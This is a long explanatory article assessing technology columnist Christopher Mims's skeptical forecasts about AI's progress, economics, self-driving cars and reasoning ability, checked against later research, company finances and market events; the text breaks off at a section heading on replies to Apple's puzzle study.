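# Christopher Mims on AI: his doubts about its abilities, its economics and its effect on jobs

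## Christopher Mims and his earlier judgments on technology

Christopher Mims is an American journalist who has written about technology for The Wall Street Journal since 2014. His weekly column, Keywords, covers subjects from phones to freight. In 2024 and 2025 he used it to argue that AI was improving more slowly and earning less than the companies selling it said, most bluntly in "The AI Revolution Is Already Losing Steam" (2024). He has also written *How to AI*, a guide to using AI at work.

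Mims came to technology journalism from science rather than business. He earned a degree in neuroscience and behavioral biology at Emory University in 2001, taught English in Japan for six months and worked in a neuroscience lab. The radio program Fresh Air introduced him as a former editor at Scientific American, Technology Review and Smithsonian, and a former correspondent and editor at the news site Quartz, his last job before the Journal.

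As a columnist, Mims interviews researchers and executives and reads their papers, as a reporter would, but he is also free to argue for a view. Many of his strongest claims come from the experts he interviews, and he decides which of them get the most space. Anyone checking his record therefore has to ask whether a prediction was his own or one he repeated with approval.

Mims's writing on AI relies on a few terms. A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content on request. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI much more capable than any person. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A token, often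 a word or part of a word, is the unit companies use to measure and bill for the text a model takes in and produces.

### Early forecasts

Mims was not always a doubter. In July 2014, his first summer at the Journal, he wrote that the password "is finally dying" and that people would soon prove their identity through their devices instead. To show he meant it, he published his own Twitter password. Phones did become a common second check on a login, but passwords were still in use twelve years later.

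In June 2017, on the iPhone's tenth anniversary, Mims described a day in 2027, though he granted that forecasting technology a decade ahead "may be a fool's errand". A voice in the ear would give directions, a display would identify faces, and software would transcribe every meeting. A "body area network" of devices on the wrist, in the ears and on the face would have replaced the phone. The transcripts arrived early, but with a year to go, the phone is still the central device.

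He was more cautious about jobs, and he wrote on both sides of the question. In December 2016 he reported the economist James Bessen's finding that the number of American bank tellers had more than doubled since cash machines arrived in the 1970s, and concluded that automation has tended to result in more wealth and more jobs. In a more pessimistic column soon afterward, he quoted the economist Branko Milanovic, who expected the devaluation of human labor to spread to people with higher incomes, and an automation executive whose customer had some 300 software robots doing the work of 600 people.

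### *Arriving Today*

His first book, *Arriving Today* (2021), is about a more physical kind of automation. It follows a hypothetical USB charger 14,000 miles from a factory in Vietnam to a front door in Connecticut, by barge, container ship, truck and warehouse. The MARE Report's *Book Review* highlights the phrase "skeleton key", which describes what Mims wanted the book to be for the past and future of automation and work.

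The reviewer Bowie recounts that in the most modern ports, robots move the containers due for collection next to the top and outer edge of the stack, which cuts the time trucks spend waiting. A ship can be in and out of port in 24 hours, Mims said in an interview for Michigan Public's *The global supply chain is amazingly efficient* (2022), and a very large one can sail with perhaps a dozen people aboard.

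Yet he said in the same interview that "supply chains are really made out of people," and that without workers to run the automation and work beside it, goods move too slowly and prices rise. His clearest example was trucking. He said that three or four times as many Americans hold the license to drive a long-haul truck as actually drive one, and that the industry's problem is therefore burnout rather than a shortage of drivers. Inside Higher Ed recommended the book to anyone who feared that self-driving trucks would soon displace the country's 3.5 million truck drivers.

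Mims found that automation and close measurement in Amazon's warehouses made human work harder without removing it. He put typical staff turnover at above 100 percent a year. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Scenes from the Supply Chain*, he blamed constant surveillance and "stack ranking", or grading workers against one another, for injury rates that reached four times the industry average in some warehouses.

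This reporting comes from the warehouse floor, during a pandemic in which demand for goods jumped and workers were scarce. It is good evidence that automated systems in 2020 and 2021 still relied heavily on people, but a warehouse visit cannot show how long that would last.

### Self-driving cars, 2021 and 2026

Driverless vehicles are the best test of Mims's early judgment, because his published views on them can be checked against five years of later developments. In 2017 he saw robot taxis as a threat to the ride-hailing company Uber, since whoever fielded them first could quickly drive competitors with human drivers "into oblivion". By early June 2021 he was more doubtful. His column of that month, *Self-Driving Cars Could Be Decades Away, No Matter What Musk Said* (2021), which the Bangkok Post reprinted, opens with a series of failed promises. Elon Musk of Tesla had said in 2015 that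 cars able to drive "anywhere" were two or three years off. John Zimmer of Lyft, Uber's rival, had said in 2016 that they would "all but end" car ownership by 2025.

Mims's own prediction was narrower than the headline. He doubted the arrival of a car that people could buy, that had no steering wheel and that could go anywhere without help. He reported that some experts were unsure when it would come, if ever, and that some thought "we may never get the self-driving cars we were promised". That could change with a complete redesign of cities or major breakthroughs in AI, "which almost no one is predicting will arrive anytime soon". Otherwise, he expected safer cars with human drivers and "fully autonomous vehicles in a handful of carefully monitored areas". He also predicted that car ownership would not end soon. Because he named no year, his forecast of "could be decades" can hardly be proved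 wrong before 2040, and "if ever" makes it hard to disprove after that. It is fairer to test his reasoning and his smaller prediction about monitored areas.

The reasoning came largely from Mary Cummings, then a professor of computer science at Duke University, who ranked machine thinking on four levels:

- skill, such as staying within the lines on a highway;
- rules, such as what to do at a stop sign;
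- knowledge, such as recognizing a stop sign when a branch covers half of it;
- expertise, the ability to land in a wholly new situation and get out in one piece.

Cummings argued that the AI of 2021 failed at the level of knowledge because it matched patterns well but was bad at applying lessons from one setting to another. It could flag a roadside snowman as a possible pedestrian without recognizing that a snowman was very unlikely to cross the road. Detailed maps could fill some of the gaps, but not at a construction site that nobody had mapped. Mims drew the strong conclusion that researchers had to create AI on a par with a human for a car to drive like one.

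He also quoted an engineer who disagreed, Nathaniel Fairfield of Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Fairfield saw no fundamental barrier to spreading robotaxi services widely. "We don't think that you need full AI to solve the driving problem," he said. Waymo was then running the only commercial service in the United States without human drivers, a small one in thinly populated parts of the Phoenix area.

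Other writers expanded on the more pessimistic half of the column. The Next Web's *Why the dream of truly driverless cars is slowly dying* (2021) put the wait for a car without manual controls at a decade or more. Nearly two years later, the Journal's view had hardly changed. In *When Will Cars Be Fully Self-Driving?*, Ziegler (2023) asked three experts that question, and the subheading said the technology was nowhere near ready to replace human drivers.

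Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that by November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June, the company counted 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. These are Waymo's own figures. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the cars and their software change so often that data from past miles is an uncertain guide to the current fleet's safety.

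An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, over roughly 50 million miles (reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objected that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than the data for human drivers. The exact percentage may therefore be off, but only a very large error would reverse a threefold difference.

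So Fairfield was right about robotaxis and Mims's strong conclusion was wrong. Waymo built a large and apparently safer service without a machine that had a human's general understanding. The phrase "a handful of carefully monitored areas" understated how much driving such a service could do. The remark about breakthroughs also looks weaker now, since ChatGPT appeared seventeen months later, although its advance was in language, not driving.

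But the weakness that Cummings described remains. In 2021 Mims mentioned that traffic cones at a construction site had confused a Waymo car. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo had also paused these rides nationwide earlier in the year, after similar incidents in May, but the regulator found that the company's corrections had not fixed the fault. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

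Mims doubted the arrival of the car Musk had promised, one that goes anywhere without help, and his caution still holds five years on. Waymo's taxi, by contrast, belongs to a fleet, works in selected cities, and can call on remote staff when it gets stuck. "It is not autonomous driving," said Reimer, who prefers the term "highly automated".

### The errors he admitted

On May 16, 2024, after ten years and nearly 500 articles, Mims published "What I Got Wrong in a Decade of Predicting the Future of Tech". He drew five lessons from his mistakes: disruption is overrated; human factors are everything; everyone is susceptible to one particular kind of tech nonsense; bubbles are useful even when they are wasteful; and people have more power over technology than they think. Bellard's *Getting the Future of Health Care Wrong* lists these lessons and applies them to medicine.

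In most of the errors behind these lessons, Mims had expected new things to win sooner and more completely than they did. He had believed that nimble startups would topple slow incumbents, but the incumbents were able to copy, buy or learn from them. He had also assumed that an invention needs only to exist to change lives, a fallacy he calls "technological determinism". "I've made this error again and again," he wrote, in a passage quoted by the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2024). He later came to think that habit slows adoption, because people do not coldly maximize their own productivity.

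But Mims also concluded that bubbles can produce important technology. He recalled Bill Gates saying in 2014 that half of California's startups were silly and about two-thirds would go bankrupt, but that a dozen or so of their ideas would prove really important. A decade later, Mims thought Gates had been right. The last boom had produced the metaverse, which Mims did not take seriously, but also the mobile internet, automation and AI, which he did.

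The journalist Kara Swisher, whose Journal column was a forerunner of Mims's, once explained that when someone in tech hypes a product, she asks "how are they lying to themselves?" rather than how they are lying to her. Mims agreed in *Tech is ... full of people lying to themselves* (2024), which takes its title from that passage. He thought this self-deception was usually not malicious. Most startups fail, so founding one takes a degree of magical thinking, and the surest way to convince employees and investors is to believe the story first. Chief executives of large companies do the same with each new venture. A founder's evident sincerity is therefore no evidence that a confident forecast is true, though it does not make the forecast false either. The same test applies to skeptics, who can also talk themselves into things.

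Some readers immediately applied the column to AI. Matt Asay, who writes about business software, concluded from it that AI could change everything but would do so slowly, because "people slow things down". This is an argument about adoption, and it gives no reason to think that the technology itself will improve slowly.

### Questioning executives on *Bold Names*

In February 2025 Mims began hosting *Bold Names*, a Wall Street Journal interview podcast, with fellow columnist Tim Higgins, and he has used it to put his doubts to company leaders in person. Their guest on October 17, 2025 was Martin Casado, who runs a $1.25 billion infrastructure practice at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The hosts noted that the investment bank Morgan Stanley expected spending on chips, servers and data centers to reach nearly $3 trillion by 2028, and that technology companies were borrowing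 heavily to pay for it. They asked whether the bet would ever deliver returns. Casado was optimistic and compared the moment with the building of the internet in the 1990s. Swisher's question applies here, because an investor in AI infrastructure has a financial interest in believing that.

Three weeks later, on November 7, they interviewed Sachin Kansal, Uber's chief product officer. Uber had sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a driverless-truck startup, about five years earlier. It now had more than a dozen driverless-vehicle companies as partners, including Waymo. The Wall Street Journal billed the episode as being about whether Uber could stay in the race, much the same question Mims had raised in 2017. On the year-end show on December 19, the two hosts interviewed each other and asked whether an AI industry bubble would burst in 2026.

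## The 2024 case that AI was slowing down and would not pay for itself

On May 31, 2024, two weeks after listing his own mistakes, Mims published his most direct attack on the AI boom, *The AI Revolution Is Already Losing Steam* (2024). He argued that AI models were improving more slowly, had fewer uses than people had imagined and were "wildly expensive" to build and run. One reader commented that the column would be the centerpiece of Mims's next article about his errors.

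The column's argument is narrower than its headline. Mims granted that AI might transform "all sorts of jobs and industries" in the long run. He objected to the level of investment, which he thought made sense only if AI's abilities and its adoption both grew very fast. Nathaniel Whittemore went through the column section by section in *Is the AI Revolution Losing Steam?*, an episode of his podcast The AI Breakdown, and agreed with some points in each section and disagreed with others.

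### The pace of improvement

Mims argued that AI was slowing down because companies had improved language models mostly by training them on more text, and they had now used more or less the entire internet, with no comparable source left. Engineers were trying synthetic data, meaning training data produced by AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who sold an AI startup to Uber in 2016, told Mims that this had failed to improve self-driving cars and that there was plenty of evidence it would do no better for language models. Marcus saw only incremental gains over the previous fourteen and a half months, roughly the time since OpenAI had released GPT-4. Mims added that the best models were converging on similar test scores, and that free ones from Meta and the French company Mistral were catching up.

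The convergence of scores is weak evidence of a slowdown, because it can also happen when weaker models improve faster than the leader. Two analysts, Jacob Bourne and Yory Wurmser, discussed the column on eMarketer's podcast *Is the AI train already losing steam*. Bourne was not surprised that other companies had caught up, since Meta and Google had been building AI for years and Anthropic's founding drew on experience at OpenAI. Wurmser thought that similar models might hurt the companies' market value, but that this was separate from the pace of development. He believed progress was slowing for other reasons.

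The argument about data was better. Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, reported that some time after GPT-4 the companies saw diminishing returns from making models larger and training them more intensively. Researchers were still debating this in December 2024, when the programmer Simon Willison (2024) recommended an essay on it by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl. Willison wrote that many people had come to think model scaling was dead because there had been no convincing leap since GPT-4.

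But the companies had found that they could improve a model by letting it do more computing each time it answered, as well as by enlarging it. This approach is called inference scaling. They also trained reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. In much of that training, the model attempts problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. Those attempts are synthetic data, and they have proved very useful in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the result. Marcus's prediction about synthetic data was wrong in at least those two fields.

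AI's later gains were large. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The index did not exist in 2024, so it cannot show whether progress had slowed when Mims was writing, but it does show that any slowdown was temporary. Mims's forecast about pace failed because he mistook a real limit on one method for a limit on AI.

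### The cost of each answer

The new method improved models by making them do more work, which cost more money. Mims had already worried about costs in 2024. He cited a calculation by the venture capital firm Sequoia that the industry had spent $50 billion on Nvidia chips to train AI in 2023 and brought in only $3 billion of revenue. Bourne replied that no company had expected to earn the money back that year. The chips last several years, but the calculation compares their cost with a single year's revenue. eMarketer's host, Marcus Johnson, described the $3 billion as the revenue of startups, which would leave out whatever Google and Microsoft earned from AI.

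Mims thought the cost of running the models mattered more. A model has to compute every answer afresh, which takes far more computing than returning an ordinary search result. He wrote that running a popular service costs far more than training its models, though he admitted that figures were "almost impossible to come by". Wurmser expected smaller models, some running on phones, to solve much of this problem, and Bourne expected more efficient chips to help.

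Prices did fall, but many customers' bills rose. Mims explained why in an August 2025 Wall Street Journal column, *Cutting-Edge AI Was Supposed to Get Cheaper. It’s More Expensive Than Ever*. Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI told him that the cost of getting answers from existing models was falling by a factor of ten every year. But the number of tokens customers used per task was growing even faster. Mims put a basic chatbot answer at 50 to 500 tokens and a job for an agent at 100,000 to more than a million, because an agent searches the web, writes small programs and checks its own work before replying.

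The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose, with invented prices, that a customer asks a chatbot simple questions in the first year and starts using an agent in the second:

| Task | Price per million tokens | Tokens used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question, year 1 | $10 | 500 | $0.005 |
| Same question, year 2 | $1 | 500 | $0.0005 |
| Agent's task, year 2 | $1 | 200,000 | $0.20 |

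The price per token has fallen to a tenth of what it was, but the agent uses 400 times as many tokens, so its task costs 40 times as much as the first year's question. Anyone who still asks the simple question pays a tenth of the old price. The headline is therefore true only of the newest uses of AI. Even for those, a higher bill isn't necessarily a worse bargain, since twenty cents is very little for an hour's work.

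Companies that bought AI from a large developer and resold it inside their own products were under the most pressure. Ivan Zhao, chief executive of the software company Notion, told Mims that Notion's profit margin had been about 90% two years earlier and that about 10 percentage points of it now went to AI suppliers. After the coding tool Cursor changed its prices, some users used up a month's credits in a few days. Replit, another coding service, drew many angry posts online when it began charging more for harder requests, but its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said revenue had not slowed noticeably.

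Events in 2026 supported this column. According to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026), Uber spent its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in four months and then capped its employees' use of AI. GitHub, which had sold its coding assistant by subscription, started charging for usage, and heavy users were shocked by their bills.

The developers' own accounts are more mixed. In November 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it's a data center debt bomb* quoted a Financial Times estimate that OpenAI had spent more than $12.4 billion over seven quarters on computing just to run its models, against implied revenue of at least $6.8 billion. The gap may have been smaller, because the revenue figure is a minimum, but the estimate fits what Mims had written about running costs.

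Anthropic's accounts do not fit the case that AI would not pay for itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the company's filing that it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third. Over the first nine months it lost $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), or less than four cents per dollar of revenue. That is after paying for research and training as well as for running the models. Still, the company has had only one profitable quarter in seven.

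OpenAI is much further from profit. In the third quarter it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives a larger operating loss of $13.5 billion, presumably without the adjustments. These losses include research and training costs, so they do not show whether OpenAI loses money on each answer. Mims called running AI "ruinously expensive" in 2024. That no longer describes the industry as a whole, and it is unclear whether it describes OpenAI.

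### What buyers get for their money

In 2024 Mims doubted that enough customers would pay for AI. A survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn had found that three in four white-collar workers used AI at work, but Ramp, which sells software for tracking company expenses, found that only about a third of companies paid for an AI tool, up from 21% a year earlier. Mims concluded that far more workers were playing with AI than relying on it. He expected adoption to stay slow because chatbots made things up, so users had to know the subject already, and because people would need time and training to change their habits.

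James Pethokoukis (2024), in *Is the AI Revolution Losing Steam or Just Heating Up?*, published a reply three days later. Pethokoukis, who writes on economic policy at the American Enterprise Institute, thought it too early to say that the revolution was losing steam, but he told investors to think hard about every point Mims had raised. He even supplied a lower figure for adoption. Goldman Sachs, working from a Census Bureau survey, found that fewer than 5% of American firms used generative AI. (Ramp's customers are probably quicker to buy new software than most businesses are.)

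Pethokoukis disagreed with Mims about the next few years. Half of the chief information officers Goldman surveyed expected to spend at least 5% of their technology budgets on generative AI within three years, compared with 12% who planned to do so in the next year. He also cited Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which said AI had helped it cut sales and marketing spending by 11% in a quarter and produce images in seven days instead of six weeks. Yet Goldman expected most of the boost to the world economy to come after 2030, a forecast Mims could have accepted.

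Wladawsky-Berger offered an explanation for such delays from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. In their account, companies adopting a major technology first invest in redesigning their work and retraining their staff, and only later see the gains. Disappointing early results are therefore compatible with a large eventual payoff, but the theory is hard to test because the same results would appear if no payoff were coming.

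Customers then spent far more than Mims had expected. His 2024 column reported that OpenAI's annual revenue was at least $2 billion and that the company hoped to double it by 2025. By November 2025 he put it at about $20 billion. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that a year later OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over twelve months, was roughly $50 billion. It had not grown in two months and was about 20% below the company's expectations, but it was still about 25 times the figure in Mims's 2024 column.

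Mims's doubts about whether customers are getting their money's worth have held up better. The consulting firm Bain surveyed 951 large companies in 2026 and found that savings from AI were falling well below projections. "The technology worked. The value didn't arrive," Bain concluded in its report, as quoted by Axios. There were still some savings, and most of the companies planned to spend more. But a senior Uber executive said that AI spending was getting "harder to justify", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the question of whether it would show up in revenue "the most fair criticism". In 2024 Mims had expected weak returns partly because he thought the technology would stall, but many companies were disappointed even though it improved quickly.

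### Commoditization and the startups

Mims wrote in 2024 that AI could become a commodity, a product so similar across sellers that they compete mainly on price, as he thought had already happened with electric cars. Anshu Sharma, who ran the data-privacy startup Skyflow, argued that Microsoft and Google could afford to spend vast sums for years while they won users over, but startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic could not. Mims pointed out that Inflection AI had just lost a co-founder and other staff to Microsoft, and that the head of Stability AI had left abruptly.

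The cheap alternatives did arrive, many of them open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In November 2026 The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* described a report by two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives. The chairmen found that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and good. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, whose costs Mims had worried about in 2025. Philippe Rambach, chief AI officer of the manufacturer Schneider Electric, told Fortune (2026) that "quite often you can use relatively cheap models". On December 1 Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo. It passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The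 Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

Price competition has reached the leading companies too. Nolan found in Anthropic's filing that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The reduction is significant, but small compared with quarterly revenue of $17 billion.

The best models also remain clearly different from one another. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index. Forlini reports that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame for OpenAI's flat revenue. In a true commodity market, buyers would not have cared so much about which model was better. Mims was right about ordinary tasks, for which many models are now good enough, but so far he has been wrong about the most demanding ones.

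His source's prediction about startups was wrong about Anthropic. Two days before the company's listing, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. On November 19 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, raising about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By December 4 the shares were 45% above that price. OpenAI's prospects are less certain. It has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round and expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year, although a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it holds $130 billion.

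But Sharma was right that competing would require enormous sums. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with about half due before the end of 2030. Sharma did not foresee that investors would give startups the money.

### Data centers and the fiber-optic boom

Spending on that scale led Mims to compare AI with the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s. Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay cable for internet traffic that took years to arrive. Much of the cable lay unused, the price of carrying data collapsed and several of the companies went bankrupt. The cable later carried the traffic they had predicted. The comparison suits his position because investors in fiber lost their money even though they were right about the technology.

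In November 2025, Mims and his colleague Nate Rattner published *When AI Hype Meets AI Reality*, a Wall Street Journal piece built around six charts. They asked whether companies could build the planned data centers, and then whether the centers would earn back their cost.

The obstacle to building data centers was a shortage of equipment, including the house-size transformers that connect them to the power grid, and some projects were already late. Money was plentiful, and a Goldman Sachs analyst called the supply effectively "infinite". Scott Strazik, who runs the turbine and transformer maker GE Vernova, had said on *Bold Names* that nearly all of the company's output was booked through 2028. He thought meeting the projected American demand for electricity would take 10 or 15 years, not five.

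The article's estimate of the revenue AI would need to pay for itself came from JPMorgan analysts. They projected $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure through 2030 and calculated that a 10% annual return would require an extra $650 billion of revenue every year, indefinitely. That equals about $35 a month from every iPhone owner. The $650 billion figure may be too low, because a 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion, which leaves only $150 billion a year for electricity, staff and replacement chips.

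A year later, OpenAI's annualized revenue plus four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $118 billion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because when a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, Anthropic can count the full $100, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's figure would be nearer $70 billion. Either way, the two companies together earn around a fifth of the $650 billion, not counting what Google, Microsoft and Meta make from AI. Their combined revenue is more than four times what it was a year earlier, so the target is no longer absurd, but they would need to grow roughly fivefold again to reach it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it could not promise that revenue would "continue to grow at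 all".

Financing may also become harder. The Institute for New Economic Thinking cites a JPMorgan estimate that the companies' own cash and high-grade bonds could probably cover the $700 billion that data centers needed in 2026. By 2030 the need would exceed $1.4 trillion a year, more than those sources can currently supply. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) quotes a skeptic who warned that even the largest cloud companies might end up with high expenses, intense competition and small margins.

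The telecom companies had far more cable than they could use, but for now AI companies seem to be short of computing capacity. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on capacity rented at short notice, which cost it "significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. In a glut, short-term capacity would be cheap. The high price suggests that Mims and Rattner were right about the shortages, and that the overbuilding Mims warned of in 2024 has not happened yet. If it does happen, it will leave less of value behind than the fiber boom did, because chips go out of date within a few years while cable lasts for decades.

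Even so, investors have become nervous. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). On December 4, after the news about OpenAI's revenue and a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive, Nvidia fell another 8% and the data-center company CoreWeave fell 12%. The Nasdaq closed that day at 24,187, compared with about 16,700 on the day in May 2024 when Mims warned that spending on AI was probably getting ahead of itself. A crash could still prove him right, but stocks would have to fall much further for an investor who sold on his advice to come out ahead.

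## The 2025 case that AI models do not reason and are not near human level

In 2024 Mims argued that AI was improving too slowly to justify the money spent on it. In April 2025, in *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’*, he gave a reason why it might never reach human ability. He reported that a growing number of researchers saw something "fundamentally limiting" in the basic design of today's models.

These researchers start from the idea that people, and even animals, build world models. A world model is an internal picture of how something works, including cause and effect, that a person or animal can use in new situations. Language models may instead learn a "bag of heuristics", a vast collection of separate rules of thumb. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, had argued in a series of essays that this looked increasingly possible. In Mims's oddest example, some studies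 had found models using one set of rules to multiply numbers between 200 and 210 and different rules for other ranges.

Mims thought the theory could also explain why models are so large, since they would have to store so many rules, and why they need far more examples than a person does to learn them. He thought it might even explain why rival models performed alike and seemed to be reaching a plateau. He acknowledged that many AI engineers disagreed and believed their models had built world models.

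### The map of Manhattan

Mims's main evidence was an experiment in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets and used taxi records to generate millions of routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained small language models from scratch to predict the next direction. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after distances were altered to imitate traffic, and a third from routes that wandered at random.

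The models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time between pairs of places that had not come up together in training. But a model with a correct map should also allow the same onward routes from a corner regardless of how the driver reached it. On a test of this, where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-route model 0.50.

The researchers also reconstructed the map that each model's directions implied. The maps included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To test whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the random-route model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

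Mims wrote that performance "plummeted" when the team blocked 1% of the roads. The team actually kept every road open and gave each turn the model chose a 1% chance of being replaced with another legal one. The model then had to find its way from there. The team also tried higher rates. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Routes used in training | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% |
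|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

In the first row, a 1% chance of a detour at each step would disrupt only about a third of trips, since the shortest routes averaged about 40 steps. A fall of 30 percentage points therefore means the model got lost after almost every detour.

The last row weakens Mims's argument, and he did not mention it. The random-route model had the same basic design as the others and produced the impossible map that the researchers displayed in their paper, yet it handled detours easily. Its training data simply covered more places and more routes. The fragility therefore came largely from narrow training, which is a weaker conclusion than that the design is fundamentally limited.

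Models this small also cannot settle the question for ChatGPT or Claude. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns, and its training data included no sentences or maps. The experiment does prove that a model with a badly wrong internal picture can give nearly perfect answers, and that warning applies to models of any size. It does not show how often this happens in models that are also trained on books, atlases and computer code.

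Vafa and colleagues had better evidence on that point from tests of eight larger language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 on the test of consistency. This result supports Mims more directly than the map does, though GPT-4 is now an old model and was not trained to reason in steps.

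### Apple's puzzles

Mims next attacked reasoning models in "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon", published seven weeks later, on June 13. Sam Altman had just written that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". In the column, which Bownds (2025) reprinted in *AI ‘The Illusion of Thinking’*, Mims replied that new research from Apple had found little evidence that the models could reason anywhere near as well as their makers claimed.

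In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose four puzzles as their test because the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training and the researchers could raise the difficulty one step at a time.

| Puzzle | Task | How the difficulty rises |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | More disks |
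| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers along a line with one empty space | More checkers |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | More pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | More blocks |

The Tower of Hanoi caused most of the later argument. To move *n* disks, a player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

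The reasoning models were OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers compared Claude and DeepSeek with versions that answered without long reasoning. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and an answer counted only if every move was legal and the puzzle ended in the right position.

On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds eventually fell to zero as difficulty increased. Claude was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five disks and almost always failed with eight. It could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

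As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less before answering, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers gave the models the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so that they only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same point.

### The replies to Apple

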